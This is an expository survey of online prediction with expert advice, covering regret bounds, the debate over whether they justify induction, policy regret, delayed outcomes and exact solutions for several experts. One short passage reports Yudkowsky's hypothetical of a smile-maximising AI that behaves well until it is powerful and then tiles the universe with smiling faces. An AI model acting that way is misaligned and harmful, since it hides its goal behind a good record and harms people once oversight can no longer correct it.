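If the forecaster bets bit by bit, the answer follows from Cover's guarantee. Let k√T be the average of |h| over the sequences a source produces. Cover's forecaster earns |h| − 0.80√T on each of them, so it earns

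(k − 0.80)√T

on average, however the source works. With 10,000 rounds and an average |h| of 200, that is about 120. A source can hold every forecaster to this amount by tossing a fair coin for 9,880 rounds and then repeating whichever bit is ahead. Nobody can expect to win anything before the last 120 rounds, and the coin tosses contribute the other 80 or so to the average height.

The answer changes if the forecaster must commit to one prediction for a whole interval before seeing any of it. Panigrahy and Popat call a source δ-unpredictable if, whatever the earlier bits were, such a commitment earns at most δ√x on average over any interval of length x. They show that the drift of such a source can exceed that of coin tosses by a factor that grows with log T.

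To see why it can't grow faster, let r√x be the root-mean-square height of a sequence of length x, and join two such sequences with heights A and B. Given A, the expected value of B is at most δ√x in size, since a committed bet could otherwise earn more than that. The average of 2AB is therefore at most 2δrx. Expanding (A + B)² and dividing by the new length, 2x, gives

new r² ≤ r² + δr ≤ (r + δ/2)².

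So each doubling of the length adds at most δ/2 to r. Since r is 1 for a single bit, it is at most 1 + (δ/2) log2 T after T rounds. With δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the source can drift at most about twice as far as coin tosses, while committing to the entire sequence earns at most 100.

Panigrahy and Popat construct a source that reaches this order of growth. It makes a sequence of length 2n by generating two independent sequences of length n and flipping about δ√n bits of the second in the direction of the first. It builds the shorter sequences in the same way, starting from blocks of coin tosses. A forecaster could exploit a simpler source that draws at random from all sequences with a large final height. Those sequences tend to rise or fall steadily, so the forecaster can watch the first half and bet on the same direction for the second.

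A source that drifts without being predictable must also reverse often. Suppose large rises were common in some interval and sizeable falls within it were rare. A forecaster could then earn more than δ-unpredictability allows by betting on a rise and stopping after either a small loss or a gain twice as large. Large rises must therefore contain sizeable falls with at least some fixed probability, at every scale above a minimum length. Panigrahy and Popat compare this pattern to a fractal.

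These limits on commitments offer little protection against someone who can bet on every bit. Each bet on a single bit may earn up to δ, so T bets may earn up to δT, which is 100,000 in the example with a million rounds. When Panigrahy and Popat convert fractional Brownian motion, a standard model of drifting prices, to bits, a forecaster who bets on every bit earns an amount proportional to δT. They conjecture that changing a prediction may be costly, which could justify studying commitments.

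### Choosing when to predict

A forecaster that makes only one prediction can do much better if it also chooses when to make it. In *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2011), Andrew Drucker considers a forecaster that needs one safe time slot for a risky action. Each bit in the sequence is 0 if its slot is safe and 1 if it is dangerous. The forecaster may watch the sequence for as long as it likes, then has one chance to predict that the next bit will be 0.

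If every bit is 1, no forecaster can succeed. If at most one bit is 1, any deterministic rule fails on some sequence, but a forecaster who picks one of the first 100 rounds at random fails with probability at most 1 per cent. Drucker's main theorem needs a much weaker assumption, that the share of 1s so far keeps coming arbitrarily close to ε, however long the sequence runs. The forecaster can then succeed with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired. No better guarantee is possible, because 1 − ε is also the limit when each bit is independently 1 with probability ε.

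The forecaster keeps a stack of chips whose height measures its willingness to predict. For ε slightly below 5 per cent, each 0 adds one chip and each 1 removes 19, or all of them if fewer remain. The forecaster picks a random time within a long block and, at that time, predicts 0 with a probability proportional to the height of the stack. If it makes no prediction, it starts again with a longer block. While a chip remains on the stack, there can be only about one 1 for every 19 zeros, so the chip adds about 19 times as much to the chance of success as to the chance of failure. Chips that are removed quickly can have a worse ratio, but their total effect is small in long blocks. Even on a sequence that violates the assumption, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most about 5 per cent, because the forecaster may never make one.

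In Drucker's other game, the sequence can be arbitrary. The forecaster makes a single prediction, that a fraction p of the next N bits will be 1s, and chooses p, N and when to make it. For any ε and δ above zero, the forecaster has a strategy that works on every sequence fixed in advance: with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted fraction is within ε of the true one.

The strategy uses the first 2^n bits, where n is 4/(δε²) rounded up. It picks a block length at random from 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^n, then picks a random block of that length. It reads the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will have the same fraction of 1s.

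The proof starts with the whole sequence and repeatedly moves to a random half until one bit is left. The fraction of 1s changes n times, and these changes are uncorrelated. Their sum is between −1 and 1, so their average squares add up to at most 1, and the average squared change at a randomly chosen step is at most 1/n. The forecast's error is the difference between the fractions in the two halves, which is twice the size of the change, so the average squared error is at most 4/n. The probability of an error of ε or more is therefore at most 4/(nε²), which is no greater than δ.

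*Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) relates this to Ramsey theory, the study of order that must appear in any large enough structure, because a sufficiently long sequence has to be repetitive at some scale. Drucker's proof uses 2^4000 bits for an error of ten percentage points and a failure probability of 10 per cent. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) show that much of this length is unavoidable, because the best guaranteed average squared error on sequences of length T is of order 1/log T.

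Like calibrated probabilities, forecasts of this type can be accurate without helping anyone guess a single bit.

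## Do regret bounds justify trusting the past? Arguments from 2008 to 2025

Weighted Majority and Hedge give the most weight to the experts with the best records, and their regret bounds hold on every sequence. This seems to bear on the much older question of whether anyone can justify believing that the future will resemble the past. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can, because logic does not require the future to resemble the past, and inferring that it will from the past success of such beliefs would be circular. Since 2008 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has argued that regret bounds solve Hume's problem.

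### Induction about methods

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, traces the idea to Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the 1930s that induction is justified if it succeeds whenever any method does, even without a guarantee of success. Reichenbach's rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If a long-run frequency exists, the estimate converges to it, and if none exists, he argued, no method can succeed.

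The last claim is false. In the sequence 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, …, where each block is twice as long as the one before, the share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, yet a forecaster who knows the pattern predicts every bit correctly. Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice this forecaster's record and start to trust the forecaster, but he never worked out how one rule could both predict the sequence and judge forecasters.

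Schurz separates the jobs. Object-induction extrapolates from past events, while meta-induction extrapolates from the records of prediction methods. His argument has two steps:

1. Meta-induction is close to optimal in every possible world, compared with the methods whose predictions the forecaster can see. This is the regret bound, so it needs no assumption that nature is uniform. It even covers fortune-tellers, because a forecaster who can hear a successful one will soon copy her.
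2. So far, object-induction has done better than its rivals. Meta-induction therefore favours it now.

The second step appeals to experience, but Schurz denies that it is circular, because the first step has already justified relying on track records.

Schurz's first proposed rule weights each method by how far it is ahead of the forecaster and ignores those behind. Its regret per round is at most √(N/T), where N is the number of methods and T the number of rounds. With 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, this bound allows 32 more mistakes per hundred rounds than the best method makes, compared with 1.9 for Hedge. The choice of rule affects only how fast the regret per round shrinks, and Schurz also uses exponential weights.

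Sterkenburg judges that the argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim". He avoids the difficulty of defining object-induction by identifying it with the scientific method, whose rivals include horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. But he concludes that the argument can at best justify following science for now, since the weights may shift later. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the argument from the next few predictions to general laws. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions the second step, from justifying meta-induction to justifying object-induction.

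### Forecasting without a model of the data

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a more practical argument, against the belief that only Bayesian methods can do without strong assumptions about the data. His example is a gambler who sees how a billion other people bet on each horse race before placing his own bet. After a fairly small number of races, the gambler is sure to have done almost as well as the best of them, however their bets are correlated. If losses range from 0 to 1, Hedge's regret bound is 10 per hundred races after 1,000 races and 3.2 per hundred after 10,000.

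Steinhardt compares the assumptions and guarantees of Bayesian and online learning. A Bayesian assumes that the prior generated the data and, if that holds, does at least as well as anyone else. Online learning only slightly increases the error over that of the best model on a list, and it assumes that at least one of those models has a small error. Steinhardt finds this assumption easier to understand than the Bayesian one, which he points out rarely holds.

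Readers objected that this moves the assumptions into the list. A list that covers every possible sequence makes the bound useless, so someone has to decide which patterns to leave out. Steinhardt agreed that progress requires some structural assumptions, but he valued the guarantee because it holds when the data are correlated or adversarial and when no model on the list is true.

Yudkowsky, whose dispute with Aaronson concerned randomised forecasts, asked in the comments how online learning would handle a change of context. He imagined an AI that maximises smiles. It makes people happy as long as that is the best way to produce smiles, and observers could not tell from this good record that it would cover the universe with tiny smiling faces once it became powerful enough.

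Steinhardt suggested letting the system ask its programmers for a small penalty. But he wrote that "if we make literally no assumptions, then we're completely screwed". For every program that describes the world so far, a slightly longer one gives the same results up to the present decision and then assigns that decision an enormous penalty. He added that a Bayesian prior makes this possibility improbable but doesn't rule it out.

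### Methods that nobody has thought of yet

Schurz's theorem compares the forecaster with accessible prediction methods, but people keep inventing new ones. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that an optimality result has to allow for a growing list of methods. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to lists that grow more slowly than exponentially over time.

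Hedge's formula shows why the limit lies there. Its bound on regret per round, √(ln N / (2T)), tends to zero if ln N grows more slowly than T. With N = e^√T methods, the bound is 7.1 extra mistakes per hundred rounds when T is 10,000 and 2.2 when T is a million. With 2^T methods, the bound does not shrink as T grows.

The physicist David Wolpert doubts that the theorem describes science, even with a short list. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he points out that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every observation.

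### No free lunch

Wolpert's main objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which he proved for learning algorithms in the 1990s. For bit prediction, they amount to the averaging argument: if all 2^T sequences count equally, every forecaster is right half the time on average, so following the forecaster with the best record is no better than following the one with the worst.

This is compatible with regret bounds, which limit the largest regret rather than the average. Cover's forecaster and a coin tosser have the same average regret against the two constant experts, but only the coin tosser's regret reaches T/2 mistakes on some sequences.

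Wolpert accepts that such "head-to-head" differences exist and that Schurz's results are examples, but he denies that anyone can use them to decide how to predict. In conventional Bayesian decision theory, a person chooses by expected score, so a smaller worst case is not in itself a reason to prefer a method.

Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that counting every sequence equally is a strong assumption. It makes the next bit a fair coin toss whatever has come before, so learning is impossible. Fewer than one in 10^22 sequences of 10,000 bits have at least 55 per cent zeros or at least 55 per cent ones. For infinite sequences, the assumption gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods, although there are uncountably many. Schurz sees no reason to rule these worlds out in advance.

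Wolpert anticipated this answer. He does not claim that all sequences are equally likely, and he shows that methods A and B also tie when their results are averaged over all possible priors, because the priors under which A beats B balance those under which B beats A. Schurz replies that this average itself assumes a uniform prior over priors. He is right, because an average that treats all sequences alike gives each of them probability 1/2^T.

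Other averages that look neutral give different results. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Three tosses then produce 111 with probability 1/4 and 110 with probability 1/12. The table compares the rule "repeat the last bit, and open with 1" with the rule that always makes the opposite guess.

| Assumption about three bits | Expected right guesses, "repeat" | Expected right guesses, opposite rule |
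|---|---|---|
| Every sequence is equally likely | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Every bias of the coin is equally likely | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| 010 and 101 are each three times as likely as any other sequence | 1.17 | 1.83 |

The last row supports Wolpert's point that rejecting the uniform distribution does not help induction unless one also says which distribution to use instead. He believed that Schurz had chosen the distribution in the middle row, and objected that statistical physics relies on counting individual arrangements equally. Schurz denies ever having preferred that distribution.

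Wolpert also observes that for any method that trusts good records, there are priors under which the opposite method does better than chance and the original does worse. For example, a forecaster who copies the leading constant expert is wrong in every round of the alternating sequence, so the opposite rule is always right.

Schurz replies that his theorem covers this rival as soon as the meta-inductivist can see its predictions. With the rival as a third expert, Hedge makes at most √(50 ln 3), or 7.4, expected mistakes in 100 rounds of that sequence. The reply is correct, but it depends on adding the rival to the list of experts. An adversary can always produce another sequence on which all three experts do poorly, and Hedge can then make many mistakes even if its regret is small.

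### Russell's chicken

In 1912 Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Suppose the feeding lasts 1,000 days, and that one expert predicts food every day while another never does. Over those 1,000 days, Randomised Weighted Majority with β = 1/2 makes 1.26 expected mistakes, nearly all in the first week, and the expert who predicts food makes none. On day 1,001 the algorithm and that expert are both wrong, so the algorithm's regret is still 1.26 after the chicken dies.

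The bound also gives every day the same weight. If the last mistake causes 1,000 times the loss of any other, the losses no longer lie between 0 and 1, and Hedge's bound must be multiplied by 1,000. It becomes about 18,600 for the 1,001 days, although the chicken cannot lose more than 2,000 in total.

The pool could also include an expert who predicts 1,000 days of food followed by death. After 1,000 days of food, this expert has the same perfect record as the one who always predicts food. The algorithm has multiplied both weights by the same factor each day, so their ratio is still the one the designer chose at the start. If the designer gave the expert who predicts death a millionth of the other's weight, the forecaster starts the fatal day with odds of about a million to one against death.

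Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, uses such methods, which he names after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, to object to Schurz. At any time n, some methods have agreed with object-induction so far but will depart from it in round n + 1, n + 2 or later. Their records are the same as object-induction's, so meta-induction cannot single it out. Bakshi concludes that even Sterkenburg's modest claim, that the argument justifies object-induction for now, is too strong.

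Schurz would exclude these methods from the list because they are more complex than ordinary induction. Bakshi answers that preferring simple methods is an inductive assumption about the world. The assumption may be sensible, but relying on it leaves Hume's problem of induction unsolved.

Bakshi's second objection is that someone must specify which method counts as object-induction before anyone can check its record. Schurz and a co-author had suggested using John Norton's theory, in which facts about a particular field determine what one may infer there. Bakshi's counterexample is Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory, the inference was good because a principle of crystallography supported it. Meta-induction would not have selected it, because at the time it had no better record than its rivals.

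### The record and the belief

Perdomo and Recht use free throws in basketball to distinguish arithmetic from induction. A player's past success rate is a natural estimate of the chance that the next free throw goes in. Anyone can calculate this rate, whatever happens next, but believing that it is informative about the next shot means assuming that the process stays stable, which no statistic of the past shots can confirm. "The inductive assumption and the algorithm are effectively independent", they write, and they extend the point to guarantees such as regret bounds.

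A version of Russell's story in which the chicken survives illustrates this independence with numbers. The keeper feeds the chicken for 1,000 days, then either continues for another 1,000 days or stops for 1,000 days. One forecaster keeps its weights, and another resets them all to equal on the evening of day 1,000.

| Next 1,000 days | Expected mistakes if it keeps the record | Expected mistakes if it erases the record |
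|---|---|---|
| Food every day | less than 0.01 | 1.26 |
| No food on any day | 999 | 1.26 |

Over all 2,000 days, both forecasters have a regret below 3 in either case. If the food stops, the forecaster that kept its record has a regret of only 0.5, because each constant expert is then wrong on 1,000 days. A small regret therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to the other. Keeping the record is better if the leading expert continues to lead, but that is the assumption in question.

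A forecaster still needs records of the past to keep its regret low on every sequence in the long run. If it erased them every evening, it would toss a coin each day, and its regret on a steady sequence would grow in proportion to T, the number of days. But low regret doesn't require the forecaster to trust the past on any particular day.

### When forecasts change the bits

Regret does not account for how the bits might have differed if the forecaster had followed another expert from the start, and this omission can matter a great deal.

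Suppose a famous commentator predicts each day whether a share price will rise. If she predicts a rise, the price rises the next day. If she predicts a fall, the price reverses direction the next day. The price falls on the first day.

If she predicts a fall every day, the price alternates, and she is right on 50 of 100 days. On those same days, an expert who always predicts a rise is also right 50 times, so her regret is zero. But if she had predicted a rise every day, the price would have risen on every day after the first, and she would have been right 99 times.

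In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed measuring this difference. Their measure, policy regret, compares the forecaster's mistakes with those it would have made if it had followed the expert throughout, taking into account how doing so would have affected the bits. The commentator's policy regret is 49 mistakes.

No method can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Suppose the adversary secretly picks 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. If the forecaster's first guess matches this secret bit, every bit in the sequence equals it. Otherwise, all later bits are fair coin tosses. A forecaster who always guessed the secret bit would make no mistakes, but any forecaster has a one in two chance of missing it on the first guess, and then expects to be wrong in half of the remaining rounds. Its expected policy regret is therefore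 at least (T − 1)/4, although its ordinary regret can still be of order √T.

Arora and colleagues show that policy regret per round can tend to zero if the adversary reacts only to a fixed number of recent guesses. The forecaster can then keep each choice for a block of rounds, long enough to see what it leads to for most of the block. In the example with the secret bit, the first guess affects the whole game, so later experiments come too late.

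Schurz deals with a narrower version of the problem, in which a bit depends on the guess made in the same round and the bound for randomised guesses fails. As Sterkenburg explains, Schurz's remedy is to use a group of forecasters whose average guess approximates the weighted forecast. This preserves the bound on ordinary regret, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the whole group had followed one expert.

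### When outcomes arrive late

Standard regret bounds also assume that each bit arrives before the next prediction. A fixed delay is manageable. If each bit arrives just in time for the prediction d rounds later, the forecaster can run d copies of Hedge in turn, so that each copy knows the result of its last prediction before it makes another. Each copy plays T/d rounds, and their regrets add up to at most

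d × √((T/d) × (ln N)/2) = √(d × T × (ln N)/2) mistakes.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a delay of ten rounds raises the regret bound from 186 mistakes to 588. Regret per round still tends to zero as long as the delay grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor studied unlimited delays in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). They wanted to predict the results of computations that need too many resources to run. They showed that the average regret of an optimal forecaster may then not tend to zero.

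A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the game is played in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 rounds and so on. One fair coin toss determines all the bits in a block, and the forecaster learns the result only when the block ends. Even a forecaster that knows these rules can't do better than guess, so its expected number of mistakes after three blocks, or 1,110 rounds, is 555. But one of the two constant experts was right throughout the last block and made at most 110 mistakes. So the expected regret is at least 445 mistakes, or 40 per cent of all rounds, and it is at least 40 per cent at the end of every later block.

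The lucky expert won a single coin toss that counted 1,000 times. The three researchers avoid this distortion by judging forecasters only on selected predictions, spaced far enough apart that each result is known before the next selected prediction is made. In the example, they would count one prediction per block, so a constant expert would have to win many separate tosses to score well. Their algorithm eventually approaches the best possible predictions in the random settings they consider, but their bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

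### Which claims survive

Schurz's first step holds if there are N accessible methods, every loss lies between 0 and 1, each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and no outcome depends on the forecaster's current coin toss. Over T rounds, Hedge's expected loss per round is then at most √(ln N / (2T)) above that of the best method, on every sequence. The bound compares Hedge with each method's loss on the bits that occurred, not with the loss the forecaster would have had by following that method, which could have led to different bits.

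Steinhardt's claim holds only as a conditional. Under the same conditions, if some expert on the list errs in at most a share e of the T rounds, the forecaster's expected share of mistakes is at most e + √(ln N / (2T)). This bound holds however correlated or adversarial the data are, but whether such an expert exists depends partly on future rounds.

Wolpert's tie holds exactly if all sequences are equally likely, or if one averages over priors in a way that gives every sequence equal weight. It gives no reason to believe they are equally likely, and it does not contradict any bound on the largest regret.

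Regret bounds support only a weak form of the claim that successful methods deserve trust tomorrow. Following them tomorrow is part of a strategy with small worst-case regret, but so is ignoring them tomorrow and returning to Hedge the day after, since a single day's departure adds at most one mistake. Anyone who prefers the first strategy because they expect it to do better tomorrow is relying on the assumption that Hume questioned.

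## Solving the game exactly for several experts, 2016 to 2026

With N experts and T rounds, Hedge, the tuned form of randomised Weighted Majority, has regret of at most √(ln N / 2) × √T mistakes. The constant √(ln N / 2) is the best possible when N is very large, but it is higher than necessary for a handful of experts. With two experts it is 0.59, while Cover's forecaster achieves 0.40.

For fifty years nobody had an exact solution for three or more experts. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) gave the first in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, which they presented at a conference in 2016.

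### The exact game

In their version of the game, the adversary controls the experts as well as the bits, so all that matters in a round is which experts are right. The adversary chooses the set of correct experts at the same time as the forecaster picks an expert to follow, usually at random.

The game can end in two ways. With a fixed horizon, both sides know the number of rounds T from the start. With a random horizon, the game stops with a small probability δ in each round, so it lasts about 1/δ rounds on average. The random version is easier to analyse because the expected number of rounds left never changes, so the best moves depend only on the experts' scores.

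Gravin and colleagues show that the adversary loses nothing by giving every expert the same chance of being right in each round. If one expert has a higher chance than the others, the forecaster's best reply is to follow that expert. If the adversary then raises the others to the same level, the forecaster gains nothing, but the best expert's final score may go up.

Against a balanced adversary of this kind, every forecaster has the same expected score, so the regret is the expected final gap between the top score and the average score. While one expert leads alone, the gap stays the same on average, because the leader gains as much as the average expert. When two or more experts share the lead, the gap grows on average, because the top score rises if any of them is right. The adversary therefore wants as many rounds as possible to start with a tie for the lead.

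### The comb strategy

The comb strategy is a simple way to produce such ties. The adversary ranks the experts by score and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experts ranked first, third, fifth and so on are right, and on tails, those ranked second, fourth and so on are right. The top two are always on opposite sides, so when they are tied, the top score always rises by one, while the average rises by only a half. The regret that comb forces is therefore half the expected number of rounds that start with a tie for the lead. With two experts, comb is the same as Cover's coin toss.

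The same strategy works when the forecaster has to guess a bit and can see the experts' predictions first. The odd-ranked experts predict 1, the even-ranked ones predict 0, and the coin decides the bit, so seeing the predictions doesn't help the forecaster guess it.

For three experts and a random horizon, Gravin and colleagues prove that the minimax regret is

(2/3) × (1 − δ) / √(1 − (1 − δ)²) ≈ 0.47/√δ mistakes.

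They guessed that the adversary's best strategy is to set the leader against the other two experts, with a special rule for three-way ties. From this guess they calculated the value of the game for every combination of gaps between the experts, along with the forecaster's probabilities that leave the adversary indifferent between its two outcomes. They then checked that no other choice of right and wrong experts forces more regret. Comb, which sets the first and third experts against the second, forces the same regret to leading order as δ shrinks.

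The forecaster's rule is short. Let d12 be the leader's margin over the second expert, and define d13 and d23 in the same way. With ξ = (1 − √(1 − (1 − δ)²)) / (1 − δ), which is close to 1 − √(2δ), the forecaster follows

- the third expert with probability ξ^(d13 + d23) / 3,
- the second with probability ξ^d12 / 2 − ξ^(d13 + d23) / 6,
- and the leader otherwise.

When δ is 0.01 and the leader is 4 ahead of the second expert and 10 ahead of the third, the optimal forecaster follows the leader with probability 70 per cent, the second expert with 27 and the third with 3. Each figure is the probability that the expert in question would finish first if the adversary played its optimal strategy from then on. So the forecaster can simulate the rest of the game with coin tosses and follow the simulated winner, much like the shortcut for Cover's forecaster. Gravin and colleagues also prove that Hedge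 can't reproduce the optimal rule with any learning rate, or even with a mixture of learning rates.

Their computer calculations for four experts showed that the adversary's best move depends on the scores themselves and not just on the ranking. But as δ shrank, the minimax regret approached the amount that comb forces, (π/4)/√(2δ), or about 0.56/√δ. They conjectured that comb is asymptotically optimal for every number of experts, meaning that the ratio of the regret it forces to the minimax regret tends to 1 as games get longer. Direct calculation can't do much to settle this, because it has to cover about T^N combinations of scores, or 10^15 for five experts and 1,000 rounds.

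### From the game to a differential equation

Drenska and Kohn (2019) used a different method in *Prediction with Expert Advice*. Let x_i be the forecaster's regret so far relative to expert i. Let U(τ, x) be the expected final regret when τ rounds remain and both sides play optimally. When no rounds remain, U is the largest of the x_i.

Suppose the adversary splits the experts into two groups and tosses a fair coin to decide which group is right. Let v be the list with a 1 for each expert in one group and a 0 for each expert in the other. On heads the experts' scores rise by v, and on tails by 1 − v. Whatever the forecaster does, it is right with probability 1/2. Since adding one to every regret adds one to U, the expected value after the round is

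½ [U(τ − 1, x + v) + U(τ − 1, x − v) + 1] − ½ = ½ [U(τ − 1, x + v) + U(τ − 1, x − v)].

This is the averaging step from Cover's proof again, except that the adversary now chooses the direction v. Where U curves upwards, the average of two points on either side is higher than the value in the middle, by about half the second derivative. In a long game each round is a tiny step, and the equation becomes

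∂U/∂τ = ½ × the largest second derivative of U in any direction v.

With a single direction, this would be the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Drenska and Kohn prove that the value of the real game, rescaled by √T, converges to the solution of this equation. For a random horizon, with regrets in units of 1/√δ, the corresponding equation is

u − ½ × the largest second derivative of u in any direction v = the largest x_i.

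The solution also gives both sides' strategies. The optimal forecaster follows expert i with probability ∂U/∂x_i. These derivatives can serve as probabilities because they are never negative and add up to 1. If the forecaster followed some expert less often than this, the adversary could make that expert right more often and gain more than it could from the curvature of U. When the probabilities equal the derivatives, these gains cancel. The adversary does best by splitting the experts along the direction v in which U curves most, then tossing a coin to decide which side is right.

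### Two experts in full

With two experts there is only one useful split. Let d be the first expert's lead over the second, which is negative if the first is behind. U is then x_2 plus a function g(τ, d) that solves the ordinary heat equation and starts as the larger of d and 0. The solution is

g(τ, d) = d × Φ(d/√τ) + √τ × φ(d/√τ),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. From a tie with T rounds to play, the regret is φ(0) × √T = √(T/(2π)), or 0.40√T mistakes, which is Cover's constant.

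The derivative of g with respect to d is Φ(d/√τ), so the forecaster follows the first expert with that probability. This is roughly the chance that the expert would still be ahead after τ coin tosses. For a lead of 6 with 49 rounds left, the probability is 0.80, which agrees with Cover's exact algorithm.

For a random horizon, Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, give the solution as a warm-up. Let f(d) be the value when the second expert's x is zero and the first leads by d. The equation becomes

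f − ½ f″ = d, with solutions f = d + A e^(−√2 d) + B e^(√2 d).

B must be zero because regret can't grow exponentially with the lead. At a tie the forecaster follows each expert with probability 1/2, so f′(0) = 1/2 and A = 1/(2√2). The regret starting from a tie is therefore 0.354/√δ, and the forecaster follows the leader with probability 1 − ½ e^(−√2 d). With δ = 0.01, a lead of 6 is 0.6 in these units, and the forecaster follows the leader with probability 0.79.

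The two constants are consistent, since the average √T in a game with a random horizon is about 0.886/√δ, and 0.399 × 0.886 = 0.354. With more experts, this calculation could overstate the random-horizon regret, because an adversary who knows the length of the game may be able to exploit that knowledge. The calculation is exact to leading order whenever one splitting rule is best for every length. In that case, the fixed-horizon constant is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times the random-horizon constant.

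*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, a 2022 paper, turns the continuous solution into a practical algorithm with regret of at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3 mistakes, including for losses anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 41 mistakes, compared with 59 for Hedge's bound. The standard way of running Cover's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to T², which the new method avoids.

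### Four experts, then five

Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, confirmed the conjecture for four experts and a random horizon. They replaced the coin tosses with continuous random motion and calculated how often the two leaders meet if the adversary plays comb. They then checked that comb gives the largest second derivative for every combination of scores. A 2020 paper did the same for a fixed horizon. With four experts, setting the first and fourth against the second and third is also optimal.

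Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, gave the first evidence against comb for five experts. Another ranking strategy forced more regret in computer experiments. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir (2024), in *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice*, then solved the random-horizon equation numerically for up to ten experts. Their results suggested that comb stops being optimal at five, where the best strategy sets the first and third experts against the other three. This strategy differs from comb only in moving the fifth expert to the other side. For six or more experts, no fixed split seemed to be best everywhere.

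In September 2026 Calder and Drenska proved the five-expert result for a random horizon. They first assumed that the new split was optimal. Along any line in that direction, the equation then reduces to the kind that appears in the two-expert case, and conditions at ties between experts determine the remaining constants. The resulting formula gives a regret from a five-way tie of

45π² / (512√2) × 1/√δ ≈ 0.613/√δ mistakes.

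Most of the work was checking that no other split has a larger second derivative for any combination of scores. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, independently found the same solution and checked the inequalities without a computer-assisted proof. Calder and Drenska then solved the fixed-horizon game in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026), with a constant of 0.692. They developed their proofs with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and the proof checker Lean verified the main theorems, assuming some established results.

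### No fixed split for six or more

In October 2026, Calder and Drenska proved in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that no fixed split by rank is optimal for every combination of scores when there are six or more experts, whether the horizon is fixed or random.

Suppose such a split existed for six experts. If the last expert is too far behind to catch up, the game is effectively a five-expert game. The same paper shows that the only fixed split that is optimal for five experts sets the first and third against the second, fourth and fifth, so the six-expert split must do the same. Next suppose that the leader is far ahead of everyone else. The paper calculates the value of the game in this case and shows that an optimal split can put at most one other expert on the leader's side. The third expert is already there, so the sixth must join the larger group. But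 that split fails when three experts share a large lead over the other three, because it could be optimal only if the value curved more sharply than the equation permits. The argument for more than six experts is similar.

It doesn't help the adversary to choose at random among several fixed splits or to change the split according to the time left. For six or more experts, the optimal adversary's strategy must depend on the gaps between scores, and nobody has found it yet.

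### Is the comb conjecture false?

These theorems do not yet refute the conjecture of Gravin, Peres and Sivan, which concerns the round-by-round game starting from a tie. With five experts, comb gives the largest second derivative exactly when the first and second experts are tied, and the third and fourth are too. A five-way tie meets both conditions, and by symmetry any split into two and three experts is equally good there.

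Play can leave these favourable positions quickly. If the odd-ranked experts are right in the first round, three experts lead the other two by one, and the third and fourth are no longer level. But a gap of one is negligible on the scale of √T. A refutation has to show that the regret comb forces over a whole game from a tie is smaller than the minimax regret by an amount proportional to √T.

In the 4 November 2026 version of their five-expert paper, Calder and Drenska write that a companion paper proves this for five or more experts. They list that paper as "in preparation", and it had not appeared by early December 2026. The conjecture is proved for up to four experts, while for five or more Calder and Drenska have announced a disproof but not published it.

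### How much the exact constants save

The table gives the regret from a tie with a fixed horizon, in mistakes divided by √T.

| Experts | An optimal split by rank | Minimax regret / √T | Weighted Majority bound, √(ln N / 2) | Difference over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 against 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 19 mistakes |
| 3 | 1, 3 against 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 21 mistakes |
| 4 | 1, 3 against 2, 4 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 21 mistakes |
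| 5 | 1, 3 against 2, 4, 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 20 mistakes |

For six experts, only bounds are available. With a random horizon, the formulas that Calder and Drenska collect and improve put the constant between 0.615 and 0.706, compared with 0.613 for five experts. As the number of experts grows, the possible relative improvement over Hedge shrinks.

The constant is larger when the forecaster doesn't know when the game will end. Harvey and colleagues found that the optimum for two experts is then 0.65√t mistakes, with a constant about 64 per cent above the one for a known end. Before their algorithm, no exactly optimal one was known for an unknown horizon, whatever the number of experts. For general N, nobody had improved on the extra factor of √2 in Hedge's bound when *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) appeared. Calder and Drenska report that a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues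 brings this factor down towards 1 as N grows, so not knowing the end adds almost nothing to the bound when there are very many experts.

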